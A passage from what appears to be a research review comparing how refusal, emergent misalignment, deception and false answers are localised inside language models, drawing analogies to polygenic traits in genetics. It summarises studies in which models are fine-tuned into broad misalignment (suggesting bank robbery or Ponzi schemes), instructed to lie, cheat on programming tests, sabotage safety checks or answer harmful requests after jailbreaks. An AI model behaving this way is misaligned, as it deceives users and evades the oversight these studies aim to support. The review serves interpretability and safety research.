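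Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded". They are right that it is spread unevenly, since a third of the components account for about nine-tenths of the effect, but a third of all components is still a large share. Geneticists regard height as one of the clearest examples of a polygenic trait, and the DNA segments that Yengo and colleagues linked to it contain essentially all the heritability from common variants while covering only about 21% of the genome.

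The components are also very large. Each set contains seven to nine MLPs, which together have tens of thousands of neurons, and in both Phi and Mistral the set includes the MLPs of eight consecutive layers. The experiment therefore locates refusal in a broad band of early and middle layers, but it can't show whether refusal depends on ten neurons in that band or ten thousand.

The sets also write only 50–63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from components that the search dropped because each contributes too little. Similarly, early genome-wide studies missed much of the heritability of traits because many variants had effects too small to detect individually.

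Components that write about half of the direction can still have nearly the full effect, probably because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 5, and a harmful request normally produces a score of 8. Removing half of the score leaves 4, which is below the threshold, so the model stops refusing, just as it would if the whole score were removed. The percentages in the table measure behavior, so they probably overstate how much of the underlying signal the chosen components carry.

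The sets are fairly stable, though not unique. At more than half of the steps in the search, at least two components were about equally dispensable, so Siu and colleagues repeated the search and broke these ties at random. Between 8 and 12 components appeared in every run, and between 3 and 9 others appeared only in some. When all the other components were still in place, leaving out any single one made almost no difference, so a researcher who tested them only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

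Attention and MLPs seem to have different roles in refusal. In all four models, attention made the largest individual contributions, and its output changed most between harmful and harmless requests. The MLPs made smaller contributions over more layers and generally pushed toward refusal whether or not the request was harmful, though two in Qwen pushed against it. MLPs may supply a steady push toward refusal that attention adjusts to the request, although averaging over prompts can hide components whose effects vary between prompts.

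### Half of the dimensions

Siu and colleagues also infer that refusal is concentrated in particular coordinates of the residual stream. The stream has a few thousand coordinates, and the refusal direction has a value on each. When the researchers kept only the coordinates with the largest values, about half of them, the sufficient sets still had 86–99% of the full effect.

The evidence that the refusal direction is concentrated in relatively few coordinates is weak. It took between 51% and 54% of the coordinates to account for 95% of the direction's squared length. In a direction whose coordinates are drawn at random from a bell curve, the largest 55% account for the same share. The refusal direction is therefore hardly more concentrated than a random one.

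As a control, the researchers also rotated the direction at random and kept the same number of coordinates. The effect fell to between 1% and 11%. But they rotated only the direction, not the activations, so the control seems to have tested what was in effect a random direction. We would expect a random direction to have little effect on refusal, however many coordinates were kept. Keeping a random half of the true direction's coordinates would be a more informative control.

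### Moving weights from one model to another

Zong and colleagues instead studied refusal by adding it to models that lacked it. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had gone through extra safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. Mouse geneticists do something similar when they breed a strain that carries a single chromosome from another strain.

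The largest test used two 7-billion-parameter models, the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B and its partner, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers selected 100 harmful requests that RealSafe-R1-7B always refused and its partner always answered. Copying all the attention weights gave 8 refusals, while copying all the MLP weights gave 61.

MLP weights have a larger total effect on refusal than attention weights, and Zong and colleagues conclude that they dominate. But these models have about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the difference is close to what we would expect if every weight mattered equally. Larger groups of genes likewise contributed more in Boyle and colleagues' comparison. Eswar and colleagues also describe refusal as concentrated in MLPs. When they ranked individual rows of the weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B by importance for refusal, 78% of the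 top rows came from the two matrices that feed the MLP's neurons. Those matrices contain two-thirds of all the rows they ranked, so the excess is modest.

The researchers then divided the MLPs of the 28-layer model into seven blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. The block in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) had the strongest effect, with 13 refusals out of 100. Two others gave 11 and 8, and the remaining four gave between 4 and 7 each. The effect has a low peak in the middle of the network, and the effective number of blocks, calculated like the effective number of components, is about six out of a possible seven.

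A search that added one block of layers at a time chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and harmful-request set. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the six searches involve only two pairs of models, and in at least two searches this block tied with others on refusals. The researchers broke such ties by counting answers that were safe without being explicit refusals.

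### Why the blocks don't add up

Each block's effect depends on which others the researchers have already copied. As they added blocks in the order the search produced, refusals out of 100 went from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and then 61. The second block added 16 refusals, although it produced at most 7 when copied alone. The fifth added only 2, although it produced 8 alone, and the last lowered the total by 3.

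The same pattern appears at a larger scale. Copying only the attention weights produced 8 refusals and copying only the MLP weights produced 61, for a total of 69. Copying both would nearly recreate the safety-trained model, which refuses all 100, so about 30 refusals seem to need changes in both kinds of weights. Copying the first half of the layers produced 24 refusals and copying the second half produced 44, which again leaves about 30 that neither half produces alone.

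The results are more extreme for the second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of 30 requests, one MLP block produced two refusals, another produced one, and the other six produced none. All eight blocks together produced 21. Testing the blocks only one at a time would have revealed almost no trace of refusal in the MLPs.

This pattern can arise even if the blocks' effects simply add up. Suppose again that a model refuses when its score is above 5, and that each of eight blocks adds exactly 1. Copying any one block gives a score of 1 and no refusal, while copying all eight gives a score of 8 and a refusal. Every block contributes equally, but counting refusals makes each one look useless by itself. Geneticists use the same idea, called the liability-threshold model, for diseases that a person either has or doesn't have. Many small effects add up to an underlying liability,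 and the disease appears once the liability is high enough.

A threshold can't explain why adding a safety-trained block sometimes reduced refusal, as happened in five of the six searches. Some blocks' outputs may work against refusal unless other blocks are present to correct them. Part of the decline may also not be real, because the search picks the block that scores best on a particular set of requests, so luck inflates the scores in the middle of the sequence. The fall from 64 to 61 is small enough for this to matter, but on one set of 30 requests, refusals fell from 24 to 19, which is harder to explain by luck.

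The MLP weights also carried over the tendency to refuse harmless requests. In the larger test, the hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless ones, compared with 2 for the hybrid with all the attention weights. At this level of detail, the tendencies to refuse harmful and harmless requests are both found in the MLP weights.

The transplant results can be consistent with the finding that attention makes the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, because Zong and colleagues measured which weights account for the difference between two models, while Siu and colleagues measured which components produce refusal within one. An attention head that recognizes harmful requests may work equally well in both models of a pair because the original model already had it, in which case copying that head would change nothing.

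### Different kinds of refusal

Language models decline requests for many reasons. They may refuse to help with a crime, say that they can't see an image, or ask for missing information. Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of prompts that cover such cases, including harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They computed a separate direction for each set in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

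The 11 directions are related but far from identical. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Two random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.02. Directions for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for missing information or abilities the model lacks.

Despite this, pushing activations along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. The choice of direction did change how the models refused. The direction for prompts that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

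The main results somewhat overstate how similar the directions are, because the researchers report them at strengths where the models refused almost everything, and any two directions will look alike at that point. At lower strengths, the directions for the non-safety categories worked a little more gradually. When the researchers instead removed the safety direction, the models still declined about 30–50% of the non-safety requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

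Features found by sparse autoencoders may explain this. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small group of features ranked highly for all 11 kinds, including features for harmful requests and prohibited content. A larger group ranked highly for only one or a few kinds, such as features linked to legal disclaimers. The 11 directions would then be different combinations of many of the same features. Pleiotropy in genetics is similar, in that related diseases share some variants and each also has its own.

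The number of features involved in refusal is harder to determine. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) identified 110 features that matter for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. The difference may come mostly from the search, because they considered up to 20 times as many candidate features per layer in Gemma. The counts therefore don't show that refusal is 23 times as spread out in Gemma.

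In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of refusal under tighter control. A model may refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer, such as when asked about a person who doesn't exist, or because the answer would be harmful. The researchers wrote 213 groups of four prompts, each group on a common topic. Two of the prompts should produce refusals, one of each kind, and each is paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer. They tested three models and versions of them with extra refusal training.

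The two refusal directions had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Let $c$ be this cosine. The share of each direction's squared length that lies along the line midway between them is

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

or about 85–90% here. The formula gives 50% even for two completely unrelated directions, so the shared part is large but less overwhelming than it sounds. The cosines are higher than most of those that Joad and colleagues found, possibly because the prompts in each group had the same topic and wording. Differences in subject matter can push two directions apart even if the models refuse in the same way.

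Son and colleagues trained probes to separate refused prompts from answered ones and found that safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap unevenly. A probe trained on safety refusals was right 80–86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Features specific to one kind of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers. The researchers suggest that a model first selects refusal and then the grounds for it. The order of the layers fits this account, but most of the evidence is correlational.

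### Refusal and deflection

A model can avoid answering without saying that it refuses. When asked for its hidden instructions, it might introduce itself and describe its purpose. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the difference between this behavior and explicit refusal in Gemma-2-9B. They computed one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary questions, and another that separates questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, from ordinary questions. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart.

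For each direction, the researchers ablated the 250 middle-layer SAE features most closely associated with it. A second language model sorted the replies into formal refusals, deflections and neither. Each ablation mainly affected its own category and left the other nearly unchanged.

| Requests | Features ablated | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself | none | 65% | 35% | 0% |
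| About the model itself | self-reference | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | harmful-content | 70% | 5% | 25% |

More than half of the refusals lost on questions about the model itself became deflections. Hardly any of those lost on harmful requests did at this layer, although deflection was more common when the researchers intervened near the end of the network. Each row covers only 20 prompts, so a single reply changes a result by five percentage points.

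The result depended heavily on the measure. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases found that refusals of questions about the model fell from 100% to 35%, but the second language model's rating of how far each reply complied barely changed. A study that used only the phrase count would have concluded that refusal sits in those 250 features, when they mostly controlled wording.

Khindkar and Povarova then added the harmful-content direction to questions about the model itself. Gemma still refused these questions but gave different reasons. Safety-related words and phrases rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same strength had no such effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less. In this model at least, the apparently single refusal direction therefore contains information about both whether to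 refuse and what to say. But they fitted each direction with only 10 prompts per category, and their list of safety phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

### One readout, many writers

The most detailed breakdown of which components write the refusal direction comes from OLMo-3, where Reblitz-Richardson divided the effect among individual attention heads. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the total for all heads, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. If all the effects have the same sign, the effective number of heads is at most about 35, out of several hundred. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written along the direction. Refusal is therefore more concentrated than height, which thousands of genetic variants influence, but no single head comes close to controlling it.

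All of these contributions arrive at the last token before the model's reply. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively use there, with a formula of the same form as the one for the effective number of components. The estimates were between 8 and 15 in four models from different developers, compared with more than 40 at the words of the request in OLMo-3. They are probably low partly for a reason unrelated to refusal. The last token is the same formatting marker in every conversation, so activations there can differ only through what attention heads bring in from earlier positions.

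A single readout and a large number of writers are compatible because the residual stream adds. If $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds to the stream and $\theta$ is the threshold, a simple model of refusal is

$$\text{refuse if} \quad d \cdot x_{\text{start}} + \sum_i d \cdot c_i > \theta$$

Later layers depend only on the total on the left, so one head contributing 6 units has the same effect as sixty heads contributing a tenth of a unit each. The decision can therefore depend on one number without training having to concentrate the contributions in one component. Under the same formula, a single neuron can be enough if it writes strongly enough along $d$ to pass the threshold alone. The formula is also consistent with the finding by Eswar and colleagues that two nearly disjoint sets of weight rows can each install refusal, since different contributions can add up to the same total.

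Many of the components that write to the refusal direction may respond to one upstream signal that a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this signal by swapping parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests. In OLMo-3, swapping the 16 main dimensions of the model's moral concepts reproduced about 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgments but only 24% of its effect on refusal, so refusal there seems to depend mostly on a narrower cue for harm. The difference is uncertain, because the test had only 42 pairs and a confidence interval for a related comparison includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test at an earlier layer gave 79% for moral judgments and 85% for refusal. Two models can therefore have similar-looking refusal directions that respond to different things.

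LDL cholesterol plays a similar role in heart disease. Variants in many genes raise or lower it, and its total level then affects the arteries. A doctor can measure it with one blood test and lower it with one drug, without knowing which variants a patient carries.

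## Where misalignment, deception and false answers sit

Developers train models to refuse, using many examples that call for similar responses. Refusal may depend on a single direction only because of that training. Developers don't intend models to praise dictators or make up facts, so the components that produce those behaviors could be arranged differently.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) revealed emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on insecure code, using 6,000 coding requests. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. None of these questions were related to the training data. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented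 the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to have responded to the apparent intent behind the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then produced the effect without code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The wrong advice in each field caused broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields did not. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

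A second language model usually scores the answers. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold on the same answers changes the rate substantially, so percentages from different studies aren't comparable. The effect is weaker in some models. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 2–5% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the version trained on the security-course data.

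### How small a change is enough

Researchers often fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind is a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + s\, b\, a^{\top}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors and $s$ is a fixed scale. The adapter computes one number from the matrix's input, $a \cdot x$, and adds that multiple of $b$ to the output. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, training sets 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million.

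Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Wang and colleagues, found that one such adapter on a single matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They also found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In 14-billion-parameter models, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, while 99% remained coherent.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter but found less support for some related claims. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's vector turns sharply just as misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad advice, then good, then bad again, and saw a sharp turn only in the first phase. In general, such turns did not track the model's behavior.

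A rank-1 adapter is one part if we count adapters, but it can slightly change all 26 million weights in the matrix. The result also shows only that a tiny change is sufficient, because Turner and colleagues restricted training to that change. Unrestricted fine-tuning may spread the same effect over many layers.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for what separately trained models have in common. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from several models fine-tuned on different data made them more aligned. Similarly, one direction has a large effect on refusal.

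### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the features behind the change in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using text from before its assistant training. They then:

1. ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most;
2. added each of these features to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misalignment;
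3. adjusted the strength for the most promising ones, so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The toxic-persona feature increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. It also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

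The researchers kept the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that steered the model best. Other features may also have had an effect, so the small number doesn't show that misalignment is concentrated in so few. Adding a feature tests whether it can cause misalignment, but doesn't measure how much of a fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on it. Different features led to different kinds of bad behavior, and no single feature reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model.

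In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested misalignment, and 25 of these could each cause misalignment alone. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, associated with requests for an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time in any of the four models.

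How much a feature's activation had changed didn't predict how strongly the feature affected behavior. Features picked at random from the same list, the 200 with the largest changes, almost never caused misalignment. Ranking features by this change is similar to an association study, and here it narrowed the search without identifying the causes.

### Which attention heads carry the change

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then tested all 368 attention heads in the earlier layers by copying each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measuring how far the activations moved along that direction. Three heads were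 among the five with the largest effects in all three versions.

They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with those from the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Share of the shift along the direction from the top five heads | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads reverted | With random heads reverted |
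|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 22% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 48% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 52% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The first column of percentages is the researchers' figure for the five heads divided by their figure for the full difference between the models. Five of the 368 heads account for a large part of the shift, but between 48% and 78% of it comes from elsewhere. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 41–75%, which is more than the heads' share of the shift. As with refusal, a threshold may explain this, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30.

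The evidence is still limited, because each rate comes from 16 answers to each of only nine prompts and all three versions share one base model. The heads may also be passing on changes that earlier MLPs made, in which case reverting the heads would reduce misalignment even if fine-tuning had barely changed the heads themselves.

### The trigger and the machinery

A rank-1 adapter with about 10,000 numbers is too small to contain everything a model needs to describe a Ponzi scheme in fluent English. The model already had that knowledge, and fine-tuning changed when it uses it. We therefore have to distinguish the size of the change that makes a model misaligned from the size of the machinery that produces the misaligned answers. A small change can affect a lot of machinery, much as one genetic variant near *KLF14* changes the activity of 385 other genes.

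As with heritability, a small adapter can account for the whole difference in behavior between two models, even if both models need most of their weights to produce their behavior.

Nadaf tested whether the mechanism exists before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. He used the differences in activations to compute a four-dimensional subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) for each of four topics, including code. Subspaces for different topics overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

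Adding this persona subspace to the original model's activations, without changing any weights, produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. When Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

He also tried removing the subspace from the weight updates while leaving the activations alone. This made no difference, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. Training could apparently produce the same activations through other weight changes, so the subspace seems to matter because later layers read from it, not because training has to make its changes there.

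However, removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which was giving bad advice. That alone may explain why the broad misalignment disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that misalignment can use mechanisms the model already has, but weaker evidence that it spreads because of this subspace in particular.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closer to measuring the machinery itself. They studied how models produce harmful answers after a jailbreak has got past refusal. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ on harmful answers:

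$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

A strongly negative value means the weight supports the harmful answer. The researchers set the weights with the most negative values to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact. Removing weights found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

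These weights are necessary but far from sufficient, since a model that keeps only them doesn't work at all. The method also excludes weights that ordinary tasks need, so it counts only those that are fairly specific to harm. Most of the weights a model uses to give a harmful answer are probably ones it uses to give any answer.

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. Removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment, but the model still learned the narrow bad behavior. The two can therefore be at least partly separated, though Nadaf's experiment did not separate them.

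A small set of features that seems necessary for misalignment may be necessary only at first. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reverse misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction. Across six domains, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%, and the models still learned most of the narrow task. But when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), the misalignment gradually returned, and the researchers found other features in the same layer that could now produce it.

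### Misalignment as ordinary generalization

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, though the findings above could make it look like an evil character waiting to be switched on. If the paper is right, a fine-tuned model should behave worst on prompts that resemble its training data.

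They tested this with 822 prompts from real conversations. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a second model rated how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training average tended to get more evil answers.

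The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, since the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. The correlation for the three advice datasets also has another possible explanation, because the prompts closest to them were more open-ended and so left more room for an evil answer. But the correlation also held for the insecure-code dataset, which didn't have this problem.

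When the researchers rewrote the same content as either advice or coding tasks, the coding version caused about half as much misalignment on average. This is hard to explain if training just switches on a general evil persona, since the content was equally bad in both forms.

Li and colleagues also challenge the idea of a shared misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical advice and on financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. So similar datasets may share a direction, but apparently not all datasets do.

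Two other studies support the view that misalignment depends on what the model has already learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterward. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks and found that misalignment spread further to other domains when the original model had learned the task well. This may be because well-learned tasks use computations that many domains share, so changing them in one domain affects the rest. Network pleiotropy in genetics works in much the same way.

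Ordinary generalization and persona features are compatible explanations. Distance from the training data predicts which prompts are affected, and the features help produce the effect. But the evidence, including some of Wang and colleagues' results, counts against a single universal mechanism. Their model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive combination of active features, although its toxic-persona feature had also become more active.

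### False answers

A model can give a false answer without bad training data or bad intent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies what happens when a model doesn't know a fact and can either decline to answer or confabulate (confidently make something up). Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, declined to answer 147 and got 402 wrong.

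Kazei then used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to examine the model's activations just before the first word of each answer. One feature was active in every refusal. It promotes the word "as", and the model's refusals typically begin with this word ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). When Kazei added this feature on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first token changed to a refusal opening in all 30.

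But the feature controls the opening words more than whether the model refuses. Only about a third of the responses that began this way became refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same result.

Kazei searched the same 32,768 features for one that marks wrong answers and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic or the phrasing of the question. He suggests that the model attempts an answer by default and gives a false one when it lacks the fact. If so, false answers may have no common component, because each comes from a different gap in the model's knowledge.

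This negative result covers one layer of one small model. The autoencoder also captured only about half of the variance in the activations, so a marker for false answers could have been in the other half. Another model may represent correctness more clearly. On a different set of questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether an answer would be correct about 25 percentage points better than the wording of the question did, compared with only about 4 points better for Qwen.

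Models may also differ in whether they answer or decline by default. Kazei cites earlier work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in which declining seemed to be the default, and features for familiar names suppressed it. False answers in such a model could have a more specific cause. A familiar name may activate these features and keep the model from declining, even when the model has little information about the person.

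### Deception, hidden goals and awareness of tests

Lying, unlike not knowing an answer, involves a specific process that researchers can look for. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) instructed a model to lie and searched for the attention heads involved. The researchers zeroed heads one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced lying most. With 12 of the 1,024 heads zeroed, the model lied no more often than it gave false answers by accident. Removing these heads also reduced deception in longer conversations.

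The 12 heads are only about 1% of the model's heads, but this model lied because its prompt told it to, and those heads may carry that instruction from the prompt to the answer. A model that deceives users without being asked would have no such instruction to carry and might not need those heads. To check whether the heads carry instructions, researchers could remove them while the model follows a harmless but unusual instruction, such as answering only in questions.

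*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses stricter tests for a related problem, locating the moment in a model's reasoning when it commits to deceiving. It selects attention heads on a bluffing task, then tests the same heads in four other environments. The main intervention patches in activations from honest reasoning, and the control patches in activations from unrelated deceptive reasoning. If both reduced deception equally, the heads would merely be sensitive to disruption.

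*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified ten connected features related to deception using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe how an MLP turns its input into its output. Two of the features, labeled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had far more connections than the rest. Steering these two together had a much stronger effect than steering pairs of the other eight. This suggests that a few features are central, but only among those the researchers had already chosen for their connection to deception.

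Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model showed no misalignment on their main test, but it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, a less obvious kind of dishonesty. In the original GPT-4o, a feature for characters lying to each other was the second most effective at increasing this behavior, while the toxic-persona feature did not increase it. A different feature, for descriptions of crimes, was the most effective at increasing sabotage of safety checks. Deception and broad misalignment may therefore share some parts but be organized differently.

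Hidden goals are harder to localize because a model may act on one only in rare situations. Wang and colleagues mention an auditing exercise in which some teams used sparse autoencoders to discover an unwanted behavior. But a feature that reveals a goal may be only one of many parts that depend on it, so finding that feature doesn't show how concentrated the goal is.

Awareness of being tested involves at least two processes. The model has to recognize signs of a test, and that recognition has to change its behavior. Recognition could draw on many small cues, such as an implausible company name or an unusually tidy prompt, and still produce a single signal. A probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones measures recognition at most, and may only detect differences in style. To locate the second process, researchers could patch activations between two versions of the same task, one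 with signs of a test and one without, and measure whether the model's behavior changes.

### Does deliberate training make a behavior compact?

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers made misbehave on purpose. The models with emergent misalignment were trained on deliberately bad answers or rewarded for giving them, and the model in *Can LLMs Lie?* was told to lie. One partial exception is a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests because its grader didn't detect the cheating. Wang and colleagues found that this model became more deceptive, but they searched for deception features in GPT-4o.

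These behaviors are probably unusually compact because of how researchers train them into the model. Researchers fine-tune the model briefly on thousands of similar examples, which push its weights in similar directions. They often use small adapters, which limit how complicated the change can be. Wang and colleagues note that longer and more varied training may change a model in ways that are harder to find.

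The style of the training data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated the misalignment features. These human-written texts did not reliably cause coherent misalignment, even in question-and-answer form, but new answers that a language model wrote on the same subjects caused it in up to 10% of responses. The uniform style of machine-written data may make the trigger easier to learn.

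Orgad and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can concentrate a behavior. They could remove harmful answers from models with safety training with little damage to other abilities, but this was much harder in versions without that training. Across a series of OLMo-3 checkpoints, harmful answers gradually became easier to separate from other abilities during assistant training. Training a model against harmful answers seems to make the parts that produce them easier to isolate, at least for the kinds of harm the developers had in mind. Developers wouldn't have trained against an unwanted behavior they never noticed, so it may be harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

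But deliberate training can't explain all of the compactness. The persona features came from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, and adding them caused misalignment in models that had never seen bad advice. A behavior that arises by accident could use the same features, but its trigger is more likely to differ, because many unrelated parts of a long training run could each contribute a little. Models that researchers train to misbehave, called model organisms, may be like patients with single-gene diseases, whose one large cause is a poor guide to how most people get ill.

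The following comparison separates triggers from machinery where the evidence allows.

| Behavior | Unit examined | How concentrated | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Directions and attention heads | Often one main direction, but 67 heads for 80% of what heads write along it in OLMo-3 | Strong for the direction; moderate for the heads, from one model |
| Emergent misalignment, trigger | Weight updates | One rank-1 adapter is enough | Strong that it is sufficient; weak for how ordinary training does it |
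| Emergent misalignment, features | SAE features | Between 4 and 9 found per open model that are each enough | Moderate; other features can take over |
| Emergent misalignment, heads | Attention heads | Reverting 5 of 368 removes 41–75% of misaligned answers | Weak; nine prompts and one base model |
| Harmful answers after a jailbreak | Weights | 0.0005–0.001% are necessary and fairly specific | Moderate; several models, but the count omits shared machinery |
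| False answers | SAE features | No common feature among 32,768 | Weak; one layer of one small model |
| Lying on instruction | Attention heads | Removing 12 of 1,024 is enough to stop most lying | Moderate for instructed lies; weak for unprompted deception |
| Deception more broadly | Transcoder features | Two central features among ten | Weak; the researchers had already selected the ten |
| Hidden goals and awareness of tests | None in these studies | Unknown | None from these studies |

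## Redundant and interacting parts: why one-at-a-time tests mislead

Tests of one genetic variant at a time are hard to interpret for two reasons. Neighboring variants usually occur together, so several can be associated with a trait that only one of them affects. Genes also depend on one another, so disabling two can do far more or far less damage than their separate effects suggest. Language models have similar problems. Researchers can mostly avoid being misled by the correlations if they run experiments, but dependence between parts distorts the results of those experiments.

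### Linkage disequilibrium and fine-mapping

Geneticists call the correlation between neighboring variants linkage disequilibrium. Suppose that only variant 1 affects height, that its effect is $\beta_1$ on a standardized scale, and that its correlation with variant 2 is $r$. A study that tests variant 2 alone will on average find an effect of

$$\hat\beta_2 = r\,\beta_1$$

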